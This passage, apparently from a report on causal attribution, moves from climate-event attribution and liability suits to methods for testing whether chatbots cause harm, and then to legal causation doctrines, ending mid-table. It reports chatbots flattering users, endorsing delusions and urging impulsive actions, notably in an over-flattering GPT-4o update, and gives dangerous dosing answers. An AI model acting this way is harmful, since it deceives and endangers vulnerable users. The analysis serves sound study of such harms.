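Trenberth, Fasullo and Shepherd defended the storyline approach in 2015. Scientists understand well how warming affects heat and moisture, but are much less sure how it affects winds. A method that estimates the probability of the whole event may therefore fail to detect a clear effect, even where warmer seas plainly added to the rain. Defenders of storylines count missing a real effect as an error too, which they think people who worry only about false alarms tend to overlook.

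Philip and colleagues prefer probabilities but accept that storylines help explain where an individual event came from. They also mention Lloyd and Oreskes's argument that neither method is inherently right or wrong, and that the choice should depend on what people want to know. But a city can't use a storyline to work out how often to expect floods.

Holding conditions fixed can also mislead. The extreme event happened because the real conditions were close to ideal for it, so almost any change to them may make it less likely. A simulation without warming would then show a weaker event even if warming had nothing to do with it. Philip and colleagues recommend simulating a warmer climate as well. If the event is weaker in that simulation too, the results probably reflect this bias.

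Researchers still use conditional methods. LSCE's *Climate change amplified the exceptional March 2026 North America heatwave* (2026) compares similar weather patterns in 1950–1987 and 1988–2025. This isolates the effect of a warmer background climate but does not test whether the pattern itself has become more common.

### From warming to named companies

To sue, a claimant must connect the warming to a defendant. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, did this in a chain of calculations that started with a company's emissions, including those from customers who burned its fuel. They ran a simple climate model with and without those emissions, translated the difference into hotter days in each region, and used past data on heat and economic growth to estimate the losses. They estimated that Chevron's emissions caused $791 billion to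 $3.6 trillion in heat-related losses between 1991 and 2020.

The upper figure is more than four times the lower one because each link in the causal chain adds uncertainty. The last link is the easiest to dispute because economists disagree about how heat affects growth. Companies can also object that their customers burned the fuel and benefited from it, but that objection is about responsibility and doesn't change the causal estimate.

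Another objection is that a competitor would have sold the oil if Chevron had not. But a bullet that kills a soldier is still the cause of his death, even if an artillery shell would have killed him ten seconds later. Similarly, the competitor's willingness to sell may affect what Chevron should pay, but it doesn't show that somebody else's oil caused the damage.

*Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (Quilcaille et al., 2025) examined 213 heatwaves and 180 producers of fossil fuels and cement. It found that any one producer's emissions were enough to make possible between 16 and 53 heatwaves that would have been virtually impossible in a preindustrial climate.

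These figures can't be used to divide a bill among the producers, because the same heatwaves count for many of them. Even at 16 heatwaves each, 180 producers would add up to 2,880, more than 13 times the number in the study. Whether an event counts as "virtually impossible" depends heavily on the statistics. When Philip and colleagues fitted their usual curve to a Dutch heat record from 2018, the event was formally impossible in 1900 and the probability ratio was infinite. They preferred to call it "extremely unlikely", because the result rested on several assumptions.

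One lawsuit came close to testing such evidence. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide from Huaraz, Peru, sued the German energy company RWE in 2015. He feared that a glacial lake above the city would flood his house. He wanted RWE to pay 0.47% of the cost of protection, matching its estimated share of historical industrial emissions.

In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Hamm dismissed his claim. Court-appointed experts had put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at about 1%, and expected the water to be too shallow and slow to endanger the building. His side argued that the experts had paid too little attention to thawing permafrost, which can cause rock to fall into the lake, but this did not persuade the judges.

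The court accepted that a large emitter could in principle have to pay for protection in proportion to its emissions, even on another continent, and campaigners could welcome that. But because the claim failed on the danger to the house, the judges never had to decide whether warming had created that danger or how much RWE had contributed, so the attribution science remained untested.

### What made the findings harder to dismiss

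World Weather Attribution has a stake in what its studies find. *Pathways and pitfalls in extreme event attribution* lists three uses for the group's rapid studies, and one is to increase support for cutting emissions. An opponent has good reason to ask what stops the group from reaching the result it hopes for.

The fixed protocol helps because a critic can compare any study with the published steps and see where the group departed from them. Philip and colleagues also require a scientific report detailed enough for another scientist to reproduce every result. The method has spread beyond its inventors. *How to Provide Useful Attribution Statements* describes a pilot project in which several European national weather services followed the established protocols. Those services are accountable to governments and the public, whatever their views on emissions.

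Using several models also helps, because a single model usually underestimates the uncertainty, and it makes disagreements visible. World Weather Attribution estimated in *Climate change eclipses La Niña cooling in Australia to drive extreme heatwave* (2026) that warming had made a January heatwave five times more likely, but noted that models systematically showed a smaller change than observations. It also reported that La Niña, a natural periodic cooling of the Pacific, had made such heat roughly 20% to 45% less likely.

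Finally, the protocol requires the group to put the same effort into publicising every kind of result. Philip and colleagues give an example of each.

| Finding | Event | Estimated change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| More likely | Extreme rain in Louisiana, 2016 | 2.8 times (1.7 to 3.8) |
| Less likely | Cold spell in Peru, 2013 | 0.08 times (0.02 to 0.21) |
| No change found | Drought in Ethiopia, 2015 | Between 0.3 and 5 times |
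| No attribution possible | Mediterranean heatwave, 2017 | None, because the available models failed the tests for the wider area |

The group is much harder to ignore because it does not always blame climate change. But the table also shows a weakness. The range for the Ethiopian drought was 0.3 to 5, and the scientists declined to attribute it to climate change. The range for the South Asian heatwave was far wider, yet the headline was that the risk had tripled. Earlier knowledge explains the difference, since nobody seriously doubts that warming makes heat more likely, but its effect on Ethiopian rainfall was an open question. Using earlier knowledge this way is sensible, but a sceptic could fairly ask for a written rule on how much it may count.

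The dispute over Russia suggests another practice worth copying, which is to have both sides review a reconciliation before it is published. Otto and colleagues thank Randall Dole and Stefan Rahmstorf, the leading authors on each side, for reviewing their paper.

### Using these methods for AI

Investigators of an AI incident have one great advantage over climate scientists, but it covers only part of the chain.

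| | Climate attribution | AI replay |
|---|---|---|
| What investigators rerun | A model of the climate | The AI system itself, if the developer has kept it |
| The alternative | A climate without human emissions | No AI, a safer design, a pharmacist, a web search |
| How they check the method | Against past weather | Against recorded outputs |
| What the result covers | The weather, but not the deaths | The output, but not what the user did next |

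Investigators can test the chatbot itself, so they don't have to wonder whether a model of it resembles it. But the parties to an AI dispute may not agree on what alternative to compare the chatbot with, whereas climate scientists largely agree on theirs.

The definition of the event matters just as much in a replay. The pharmacy's chatbot answered "3 grams a day" in 60 of 500 runs with the outdated leaflet and in 3 of 500 without it, an excess fraction of 95%. Suppose another 100 runs in each batch answered "2 grams", which is also dangerous for this patient. If the event is "any dangerous dose", the counts are 160 and 103, and the excess fraction falls to 36%. The leaflet's publisher would prefer this broader definition. The parties should therefore agree on the definition in advance, along with the list of changes, and publish the results for any reasonable alternative.

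A replay of one conversation is also a kind of storyline, because it takes the woman's question as given. It could have the same bias. Her exact wording and set of documents may have been unusually likely to produce a bad answer, so removing any document might help. Investigators can check this by removing a harmless document instead of the leaflet. If that makes the dangerous answer just as rare as removing the leaflet did, they have no good reason to blame what the leaflet said.

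The comparison with climate science is less encouraging for tracing what happens after a chatbot gives its answer. Researchers can sometimes extend an attribution from weather to deaths, because many cities have long daily records of both. For the summer of 2026, they estimated 50,391 heat-related excess deaths in 854 European cities and attributed about two thirds to climate change. No comparable record exists of what people did after reading a chatbot's answer and what happened to them as a result.

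An expert could ask a language model to play the patient and see whether the simulated patient takes the dose. The simulation would need to pass the kind of test that climate models have to pass, and the early evidence is unfavorable. Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients did not predict the failures seen when real people used the chatbots. A simulation that fails such a test could not support a finding under a rule like World Weather Attribution's.

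A useful model would have to predict how often patients whose data were not used to fit it would follow the chatbot's answer, check the box or ring the pharmacy. Even then, it would describe patients like the woman, and she may have differed from them, for example by always reading the label. Nobody has validated such a model for medical chatbots, let alone for a teenager who has confided in a chatbot for months. For now, investigators can rerun the chatbot but can't replay the patient's decision, so they need evidence from real users to connect the chatbot's answers to harm.

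## Testing whether an AI product raises the risk of harm

Epidemiologists look for that kind of evidence by comparing people who use a product with people who don't. One of the most disputed questions about AI products is whether chatbots raise the risk of suicide, self-harm or delusions. A delusion is a belief that a person keeps despite conflicting evidence. Many people speak of "AI psychosis", but *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses the term "AI delusions" instead, because a delusion is a symptom, while psychosis is a diagnosis.

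### Deaths that would happen anyway

About 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, according to WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use*. UN News (2025) gives the rate as 8.9 per 100,000 people. These are the latest worldwide figures, and they predate ChatGPT, so it can't have affected them.

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If they die by suicide at about the world rate, and the chatbot has no effect on any of them, we should expect

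1,200,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 108,000 suicides a year

That is almost 300 deaths a day, and some of these people will have told the chatbot how they felt. As with the pharmacy's fifty patients, coincidence alone would produce many alarming stories. The total depends on where the users live. UN News reports regional rates from 4.0 per 100,000 in the Eastern Mediterranean to 11.5 in Africa, which would give between 48,000 and 138,000 deaths.

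If using the chatbot raised the risk by 1%, it would add about 1,080 deaths a year from a defect that the company could fix. But the excess fraction would be 0.01 ÷ 1.01, or about 1%. A family that knew only that their relative had used the chatbot could show no more than a 1% chance that the relative would not have died without it. This is one reason lawyers in cases like Adam Raine's rely on what the chatbot wrote.

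The 1% is a minimum, as with the pharmacy's chatbot. The chatbot might cause 5,080 suicides and prevent 4,000. The net increase would still be 1,080, but the chatbot would have caused almost 5% of the deaths.

OpenAI can see some of its users' distress directly. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the groups. Among 1.2 billion users, these shares would be 1.8 million and 840,000 people a week.

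Any product with that many users will have many in crisis, so such numbers don't show that the product causes harm. OpenAI also warns that a detector for rare events produces false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the users who were not suicidal, about two-thirds of the flagged users would be mistakes. It could also miss people who hide their intentions. More importantly, OpenAI did not report what happened to the people it flagged, or how often similar people who don't use ChatGPT have such thoughts. It reported that its updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer undesirable responses, meaning answers that broke OpenAI's own guidelines, but nobody knows how many injuries such answers lead to.

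### Distress as a cause of chatbot use

A 2026 survey by Perlis and colleagues, summarised by Harvard Kennedy School, found that daily AI use was associated with depressive symptoms among US adults. This could be because AI use makes people depressed, because depressed people turn to chatbots for help, or because something else, such as loneliness, leads people both to use chatbots and to become depressed.

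There is evidence that distress leads people to use chatbots. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026) found that a fifth of the young people surveyed had asked chatbots for mental health advice. The odds of having done so were 1.89 times as high among those who had recently spoken to a doctor about their mental health as among those who had not.

A gap of that size can make a harmless product look dangerous. Suppose that 10% of non-users and 17% of users have a serious mental illness, and that the illness multiplies the risk of suicide by five. If people without the illness have a risk of 1 unit, the average risk is 1.4 units among non-users and 1.68 among users. The chatbot would appear to raise the risk by 20% even if it had no effect. That is twenty times the 1% increase that would mean 1,080 deaths.

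Following people over time helps establish whether the product use or the harm came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, more social chatbot use predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling disconnected. Because the results depended on the measure, each side in a lawsuit could cite the study.

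Studies that last this long also lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached only 439 of them about a year later. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but anyone who had died or was in hospital would have been among those not reached.

### Randomised trials

If researchers randomly choose who uses a chatbot, distress can't influence the choice. Some of the largest trials appear in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between OpenAI and MIT, and *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues instead paid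 people to stop using AI. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial that compared a chatbot with word games.

| Trial | Participants | What researchers assigned | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981, for 4 weeks | Text or one of two voices, and one of three kinds of topic | Slightly more loneliness with personal topics than with a free choice of topic |
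| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028, for 4 weeks | Five versions of a chatbot, from cold to very friendly | More attachment to friendly versions, no discernible effect on emotional or social health |
| Word-game trial | 183, for 3 weeks | An AI companion or word games | No overall effect on loneliness |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625, for 2 weeks | 14 days or 1 day without AI | Less loneliness after 14 days without AI, no significant effect on emotional state |

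Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot. Participants in all groups became slightly less lonely, but the researchers point out that holidays or the season could explain this. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and socialised less, but nobody assigned them to use it for longer, so the same rival explanations apply as in an ordinary survey. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, and the keenest averaged 28, whereas the cases reviewed in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* often involved several hours a day.

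Kirk and colleagues found a difference in emotional health of 0.00 standard deviations, plus or minus 0.05, between users of friendly and cold chatbots. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another.) This is good evidence against a large effect on the average person, but we can learn little from it about rare disasters. If one user in 1,000 got worse by three standard deviations, the average would move by only 0.003.

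The study did find a warning sign in individual patterns, as about 23% of participants felt sadder each week when the conversations ended, even though they liked the chatbot less and less. Friendly chatbots led to this pattern in roughly one more person for every 23 users than cold ones did. The pattern comes from questionnaire answers, which are not a diagnosis of addiction, and the study compared chatbots with one another. In the word-game trial, the games were more habit-forming than the AI companion.

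Zhao and colleagues came closest to testing what would happen without AI. After two weeks, loneliness had fallen by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that gave up AI than in the other group. Two weeks after people could use AI again, the gap was 0.16. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some wrote that they had asked friends or colleagues for help instead. The finding is plausible, but participants knew which group they were in. About 14% of the group that gave up AI dropped out before the end, compared with 26% of the other group. The study also excluded anyone unwilling to stop using AI for $40 a week, probably including some of the most dependent users.

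None of these trials measured whether chatbots cause suicides or psychosis, and they were far too small to do so. The research questions for the OpenAI and MIT trial, set out in advance in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), were about loneliness, socialising, dependence and problematic use. The three larger trials together covered about 255 person-years, while at the worldwide suicide rate we would expect one suicide in about 11,000 person-years.

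To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the suicide rate, researchers would have to follow about half a million people for a year, half of them with the chatbot and half without. To detect a 1% increase, they would need about 3.5 billion people. A large company could run the smaller trial. Giving people a chatbot that the company believed to be dangerous would be unethical, but the company could introduce a new safeguard for a random half of its users first and compare the two halves.

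### Studies without random assignment

Outsiders can't run such a trial, but they can imitate one with existing records. They first write down the trial they would have liked to run, including who could join, when it would start and what would count as using a chatbot. They then look for people who fit. For example, they might compare adults who opened an account in March with similar adults who had no account by then, and follow both groups from the same day. Fixing the start this way prevents the common mistake of counting as users only people who kept their account for six months, all of whom must have survived that long.

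A study that imitates a randomised trial can balance only the differences that someone recorded. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared changes in the social media posts of people who used AI companions with changes in those of comparison groups. The groups had followed similar trends beforehand, which supports the comparison. Afterwards, according to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, users of the companion app Replika showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The researchers also interviewed 18 users of AI companions, who often said they had started during a period of loneliness or grief, or after a break-up. A bereavement in the week someone installs the app could produce the same result, even if the groups' earlier trends were similar.

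Comparing people with themselves removes many confounders. Suppose researchers obtain the chat records of 300 people who went to hospital after harming themselves. For each person, they compare the week before the injury with a week three months earlier.

| Heavy chatbot use | People |
|---|---|
| Only in the week before the injury | 50 |
| Only in the earlier week | 20 |
| In both weeks or neither | 230 |

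The 230 people whose use didn't change provide no information about its effect. Among the rest, heavy use was 2.5 times as common in the week before the injury as in the comparison week. A difficult childhood or lifelong loneliness can't explain this difference, because neither changed between the two weeks, but a recent break-up could.

Researchers can test for a confounder with a negative control, which is something the confounder would also affect but that could not plausibly cause the harm. For example, they might look at how often the same people played music at three in the morning. If that was also 2.5 times as common in the last week, sleepless nights would be a better explanation than anything the chatbot wrote.

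When some confounder may remain, a sensitivity analysis estimates how strong it would have to be. A standard formula for a risk ratio *R* is

R + √(R × (R − 1))

An unmeasured confounder would have to be linked to both chatbot use and the harm by a factor of about 3.4 to explain away a risk ratio of 2. For the tenfold risk that Doll and Bradford Hill found among smokers, the factor would be more than 19, which is hard to imagine. For a 1% increase in risk, the factor is 1.11, and almost any difference between users and non-users could be that strong. Studies of this kind could therefore reveal a chatbot that greatly raises the risk, but not one that raises it by 1%, which would add 1,080 deaths to 108,000.

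### Reports of suspected side effects

Drug regulators have long had the same problem with rare side effects, which trials are usually too small to find. They therefore collect reports from doctors and patients who suspect a drug caused harm. Nobody knows how many cases go unreported, so analysts compare drugs by the share of reports that mention a given side effect. If 100 of 1,000 reports about one chatbot mentioned delusions, compared with 400 of 10,000 about all others, the shares would be 10% and 4%.

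reporting odds ratio = (100 ÷ 900) ÷ (400 ÷ 9,600) ≈ 2.7

A high ratio is called a signal. Publicity about a product can also lead people to report it more often, so a signal is a reason to do a proper study.

The closest equivalent for chatbots is a web form run by the Human Line Project, a support group. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 of its reports in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*. About half came from relatives, partners or friends. Clinicians found descriptions of delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly endorsed the belief. Four reports described a suicide.

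The form invited people to report harm, so it can't show how common harm is, and the researchers couldn't verify the accounts. They call their findings preliminary signal detection. The clinicians reading the reports agreed only moderately on which ones described delusions. About 68% of the reports concerned ChatGPT, but it's unclear whether that is high without knowing ChatGPT's share of all chatbot use among similar people. The support group's chief executive co-wrote the paper, and two other authors have received research funding from OpenAI, so both sides could object to the authors' affiliations or funding.

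Hospital records depend less on who comes forward. *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients* searched the notes of a large psychiatric service in Denmark. Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, reports that 181 notes on 126 patients mentioned chatbots, and that the notes on 38 patients described potentially harmful consequences. The service had roughly 54,000 patients, according to Futurism. But 38 in 54,000 does not measure risk, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and the notes can't show how the patients would have fared without chatbots.

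Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the study, told Aarhus University that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness. That is reasonable as medical advice, because warning a patient with schizophrenia does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. A finding that a company caused a death needs much better evidence.

In the United States, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* identified 73 patients with psychosis whose records mentioned AI. Three raters judged that 28 of them had AI psychosis, most often because a chatbot had reinforced an existing problem. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented use of a conversational chatbot, so a delusion about AI is weak evidence that AI caused it.

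Most of the 28 cases of AI psychosis appeared in the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers point to that model's tendency to flatter. But about 23 of the 40 months covered by the search came after the release, so more than half of the cases would have fallen in that period even at a constant rate. Chatbot use was also growing throughout.

### The GPT-4o update as a natural experiment

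The release of OpenAI's over-flattering GPT-4o update can be dated more precisely, to 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours.

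The Decoder's *Psychiatrist warns of AI-driven delusions as OpenAI's Sam Altman admits risks* reports that Østergaard saw a dramatic increase in accounts of chatbot-related delusions from that month. In most of the 86 reports to the Human Line Project that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. A harmful update could explain both observations, but so could growing use and the publicity about the update. The project's form also began collecting reports only in August 2025, when the summer's events were fresh in memory.

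The update could support a much better test, because OpenAI chose the dates without regard to how any particular user was feeling. A wave of break-ups can't explain why hundreds of millions of people got a more flattering chatbot on the same weekend. An investigator would need:

- the version that each account used, hour by hour, and for how long
- the dates of suicide attempts, deaths and psychiatric admissions among the same people
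- the same information for people who used another chatbot or none, to allow for anything else that happened that week
- a list of the users who tried the update before its release

An independent body could match OpenAI's records of use with health services' records of harm without showing either side the other's files. However, many accounts may not contain enough information to identify the user.

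Even perfect records could fail to reveal a small increase in suicides. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million at the time. At the world rate, about 600 of them would die by suicide in any five days, and chance alone can easily move that number by 50 in either direction, so an increase of less than about 8% would be hard to detect. Suicide attempts would be more informative. WHO suggests there may be more than 20 for every death, so investigators could expect at least 12,000 and might notice an increase of 2%. In practice, many attempts never reach a hospital, and the numbers also vary with the day of the week and the season.

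The pre-release test could avoid some of these problems. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings and how much they used it. If it chose those users at random, it ran a randomised trial. There were probably too few users to study suicide, but the company could still compare how often messages from users of the new and old versions showed signs of delusions or suicidal thoughts.

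Even a good result would only compare a more flattering version of GPT-4o with a less flattering one over a few days, whereas people in the Human Line Project's reports had typically used chatbots for a year. Morrin and colleagues also note that ChatGPT gained a memory of past conversations in the same month, so the investigator would have to separate the effects of the two changes. ChatGPT could still cause harm over months of use even if the investigator found no increase over a few days. An increase would not prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

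Investigators can also study outages and withdrawals. If chatbots cause harm quickly, harm should become rarer when they are unavailable. But losing a chatbot can itself be distressing, as the weekly sadness in Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests, so an increase in harm after a withdrawal wouldn't show that the chatbot had been good for people. Outsiders mostly have to rely on public reactions. Munira and Manikonda (2026), in *The Day My Chatbot Changed*, matched 210,840 reviews of Character AI to versions of the app and found that some releases attracted worse ratings. Investigators can use such reviews to decide which update to examine, but an angry review doesn't necessarily mean that the user is ill.

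### From a population to one patient

In 1965, Bradford Hill listed nine viewpoints for judging whether an association is causal. He meant them as aids to judgement and did not give them scores.

| Viewpoint | What it asks | Chatbots and psychological harm |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How large is the risk ratio? | Unknown for suicide and psychosis |
| Consistency | Do different studies agree? | Not on loneliness |
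| Specificity | Does the exposure lead to one particular harm? | No, the suspected harms vary widely |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | In some cases, but distress also leads to use |
| Gradient | Does more exposure bring more harm? | The evidence conflicts |
| Plausibility | Is there a credible mechanism? | Yes |
| Coherence | Does it fit what is known about the illness? | Partly, since psychosis has many other causes |
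| Experiment | Does removing the exposure help? | Slightly, for loneliness |
| Analogy | Do similar exposures do similar harm? | Perhaps, since giving up social media improved well-being in some trials |

The case that AI products raise the risk of harm is strongest on plausibility. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that a vulnerable person and a chatbot that flatters and invents facts can build up a delusion together. This explanation is easy to believe, which is a reason to treat it with caution.

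It is hard to define the dose when testing for a dose-response gradient. Fang and colleagues found more loneliness among people who used the chatbot for longer each day. Zhao and colleagues found that the benefit of stopping did not depend on daily use but was larger for people with older accounts. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, moderately friendly chatbots produced more attachment than the friendliest ones.

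Bradford Hill's viewpoints concern general causation. To judge whether a drug harmed a single patient, doctors often use a scale from WHO and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (WHO-UMC). Its four main categories are "certain", "probable", "possible" and "unlikely". A case is "possible" if the timing is reasonable but an illness or another drug could also explain the problem. It is "probable" if those explanations are unlikely and the patient improved after stopping the drug. "Certain" requires more, including, if necessary, that the problem returned when the patient took the drug again.

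The Naranjo score, from 1981, assigns points to the answers to ten questions about similar considerations. A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

In an invented case, a 34-year-old engineer with no psychiatric history starts discussing physics with a chatbot. After three weeks he is talking to it for five hours a night, sleeping for three, and convinced that he has discovered a new law of nature, and the chatbot agrees. Three weeks later he spends his savings on a machine to prove it, and his sister takes him to hospital. Doctors give him an antipsychotic drug and take away his phone, and the belief fades within ten days. A month after going home he stops taking the drug and returns to the chatbot, and the belief comes back within a week.

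His family and the chatbot's developer each hire an expert to work out the score.

| Naranjo question, shortened | Family's expert | Developer's expert |
|---|---|---|
| Are there conclusive earlier reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 |
| Did it begin after the exposure? | +2 | +2 |
| Did it improve when the exposure stopped? | +1 | 0 |
| Did it return when the exposure restarted? | +2 | 0 |
| Could other causes alone explain it? | −1 | −1 |
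| Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | 0 | 0 |
| Was there a toxic amount of the drug in the blood? | 0 | 0 |
| Did it vary with the dose? | +1 | 0 |
| Has the patient reacted this way before? | 0 | 0 |
| Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | +1 |
| **Total** | **7 (probable)** | **2 (possible)** |

The experts agree on what happened but differ on how to score it. The engineer stopped using the chatbot when he started an antipsychotic drug, and later resumed using it when he stopped the drug, so either change could explain both his recovery and his relapse. He spent more hours with the chatbot as the belief grew, but the belief may have kept him awake and led to the longer use. The question about earlier reports depends on general causation, which nobody has settled. On the WHO-UMC scale, the case would be "possible", because a first episode of psychosis could also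 explain it.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a real case with a similar ambiguity. It concludes that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause.

Some of the questions don't carry over to chatbots. There is no blood test for chatbot use and no known toxic amount of it. A placebo would have to be a chatbot that seemed the same but lacked the harmful ingredient, and nobody has established what that ingredient is. A drug leaves the body after a patient stops taking it, but the engineer remembers what the chatbot told him, so a delusion that persisted after he stopped would not rule out the chatbot as the cause. If he restarts after an update, he may be talking to a different model. A doctor could not ethically restart the exposure as a test, and would have to rely on patients who went back on their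 own.

The score works worst for suicide, because nobody can observe whether a person who has died improves after stopping use or relapses after restarting it. Without points for those two questions, or for the placebo and blood test questions, the highest possible total is 8, so no suicide could count as "definite". A person who was already depressed would usually score much lower, even if the chatbot had encouraged the suicide.

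One advantage chatbots have over drugs is that they can leave a record of the exposure. If the engineer's conversations survive, an investigator can check whether he or the chatbot first suggested that he had discovered a law of nature, and whether the chatbot talked him out of any doubts. A revised score could replace the question about blood with questions like these. Researchers would first have to test the revised score on cases with known causes, but hardly any such cases exist.

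## The legal tests of causation and the standard of proof

A court has to answer yes or no on the evidence in front of it, without waiting for researchers to test a better score. In most civil cases the claimant must show that each part of the claim is "more likely than not" true, which means more than 50% probable.

In the medicine case, doctors put the chance that the overdose caused the hospital stay at 52%. If the judge agrees and the woman proves the rest of her claim, the pharmacy pays for the whole stay, not 52% of it. At 49% it would pay nothing. Suppose 100 patients sue, and there is a 60% chance in each case that the chatbot harmed the patient. All 100 win, although the chatbot harmed only about 60 of them. If the chance is 40%, all 100 lose, including the 40 or so it did harm. No other yes-or-no rule would produce fewer wrong verdicts, but when many cases are similar, the errors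 under this one can all favor the same side.

Judges seldom calculate like this, and some distrust bare statistics. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a woman said that a bus had forced her off the road at night. She couldn't identify the bus, but only one company was licensed to run buses on that street. The highest court in Massachusetts held that this was not enough, because it showed only that the bus probably belonged to that company. By the same reasoning, a patient could not prove which company's model had answered her merely by showing that one company supplies 80% of pharmacy chatbots.

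### Factual cause and legal cause

Courts divide causation into a factual question and a legal one. The factual question is usually whether the harm would have occurred but for the defendant's conduct (the "but-for" test). In California, jurors instead decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm.

That wording goes back to *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991). A 12-year-old boy who could not swim drowned in a lake on an outing with a friend's family. The jury found the friend's parents negligent but found that their negligence was not a "proximate cause" of his death. California's Supreme Court concluded that this phrase had probably misled the jurors into looking for the cause closest to the death in time or space, and told trial judges to use the substantial-factor test instead. Ayanian cites the case in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their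 Chatbots* and expects negligence suits over chatbots to depend on causation too.

Under California's standard jury instruction, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. The instruction normally adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, so the newer substantial-factor test usually includes the but-for test. Judges omit this addition mainly when each of two causes would have been enough alone to produce the harm.

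The legal question is whether the harm was too remote or surprising for the defendant to have to pay for it. In the *Wagon Mound* case (1961), a ship's crew spilled oil in Sydney harbour. Sparks from welding set it alight, and the fire damaged a wharf. Although the spill was a but-for cause of the damage, the defendant won because the damage was not of a foreseeable kind. The trial judge had found that nobody could reasonably have expected that type of oil to burn on water.

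A later act can also break the link, and lawyers call such an act a superseding cause. If a nurse treating the woman's overdose carelessly gave her the wrong drug, the pharmacy would probably still be liable for the result, since US courts generally treat ordinary medical mistakes as a foreseeable consequence of injuring someone. If the nurse deliberately poisoned her, that would probably break the link. Foreseeability is a judgement about how far liability should reach, so no replay or risk ratio can settle it.

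### When nobody can prove the but-for cause

Sometimes it is clear that one of several careless defendants caused the harm, but no one can show which one. Courts have made a few exceptions for such cases, each with limits that matter for AI.

**Material increase in risk.** Arthur Fairchild had worked for more than one employer that negligently exposed him to asbestos. He died of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, and it was medically impossible to identify whose asbestos had caused it. Under the but-for test, each employer could have avoided liability by arguing that another's asbestos might have been the cause. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), the House of Lords, then the highest UK court, held that an employer could be liable for having materially increased the risk of the disease.

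The increase in risk can be small. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held an employer liable although its asbestos had raised a woman's risk by only 18%. The excess fraction is 0.18 ÷ 1.18, or about 15%, far below what "more likely than not" normally requires.

The engineer who believed he had discovered a law of nature might try to use this rule if three companies' chatbots had all carelessly endorsed his belief. But the rule would help him only with specific causation, not general causation. Everyone in *Fairchild* agreed that asbestos causes mesothelioma, whereas nobody has settled whether chatbots cause psychosis.

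His other risks would also make causation harder to prove. In *Wilsher v Essex* (1988), a premature baby who had received too much oxygen went blind, but several conditions common in premature babies could also have blinded him. The House of Lords refused to presume that the oxygen was to blame, and the judges in *Fairchild* left that decision standing. A chatbot that was one possible cause alongside drugs, lost sleep and family illness looks more like the oxygen in *Wilsher* than the asbestos in *Fairchild*.

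**Market share.** In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit his eye. California's Supreme Court held both liable unless one could prove that the shot was not his. The same court had to adapt this rule in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell blamed her cancer on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES, and she couldn't find out which one had made her mother's pills. The court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its share unless it proved that it could not have supplied the pills.

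This exception best fits an output nobody can trace. Suppose a health website sends each question to one of three companies' models and keeps no record of which one answered. A visitor prints out a dangerous answer, follows it and falls ill. Investigators then replay the question on all three models.

| Model | Share of the website's questions | Replays with the dangerous answer | Probability that it wrote this answer |
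|---|---|---|---|
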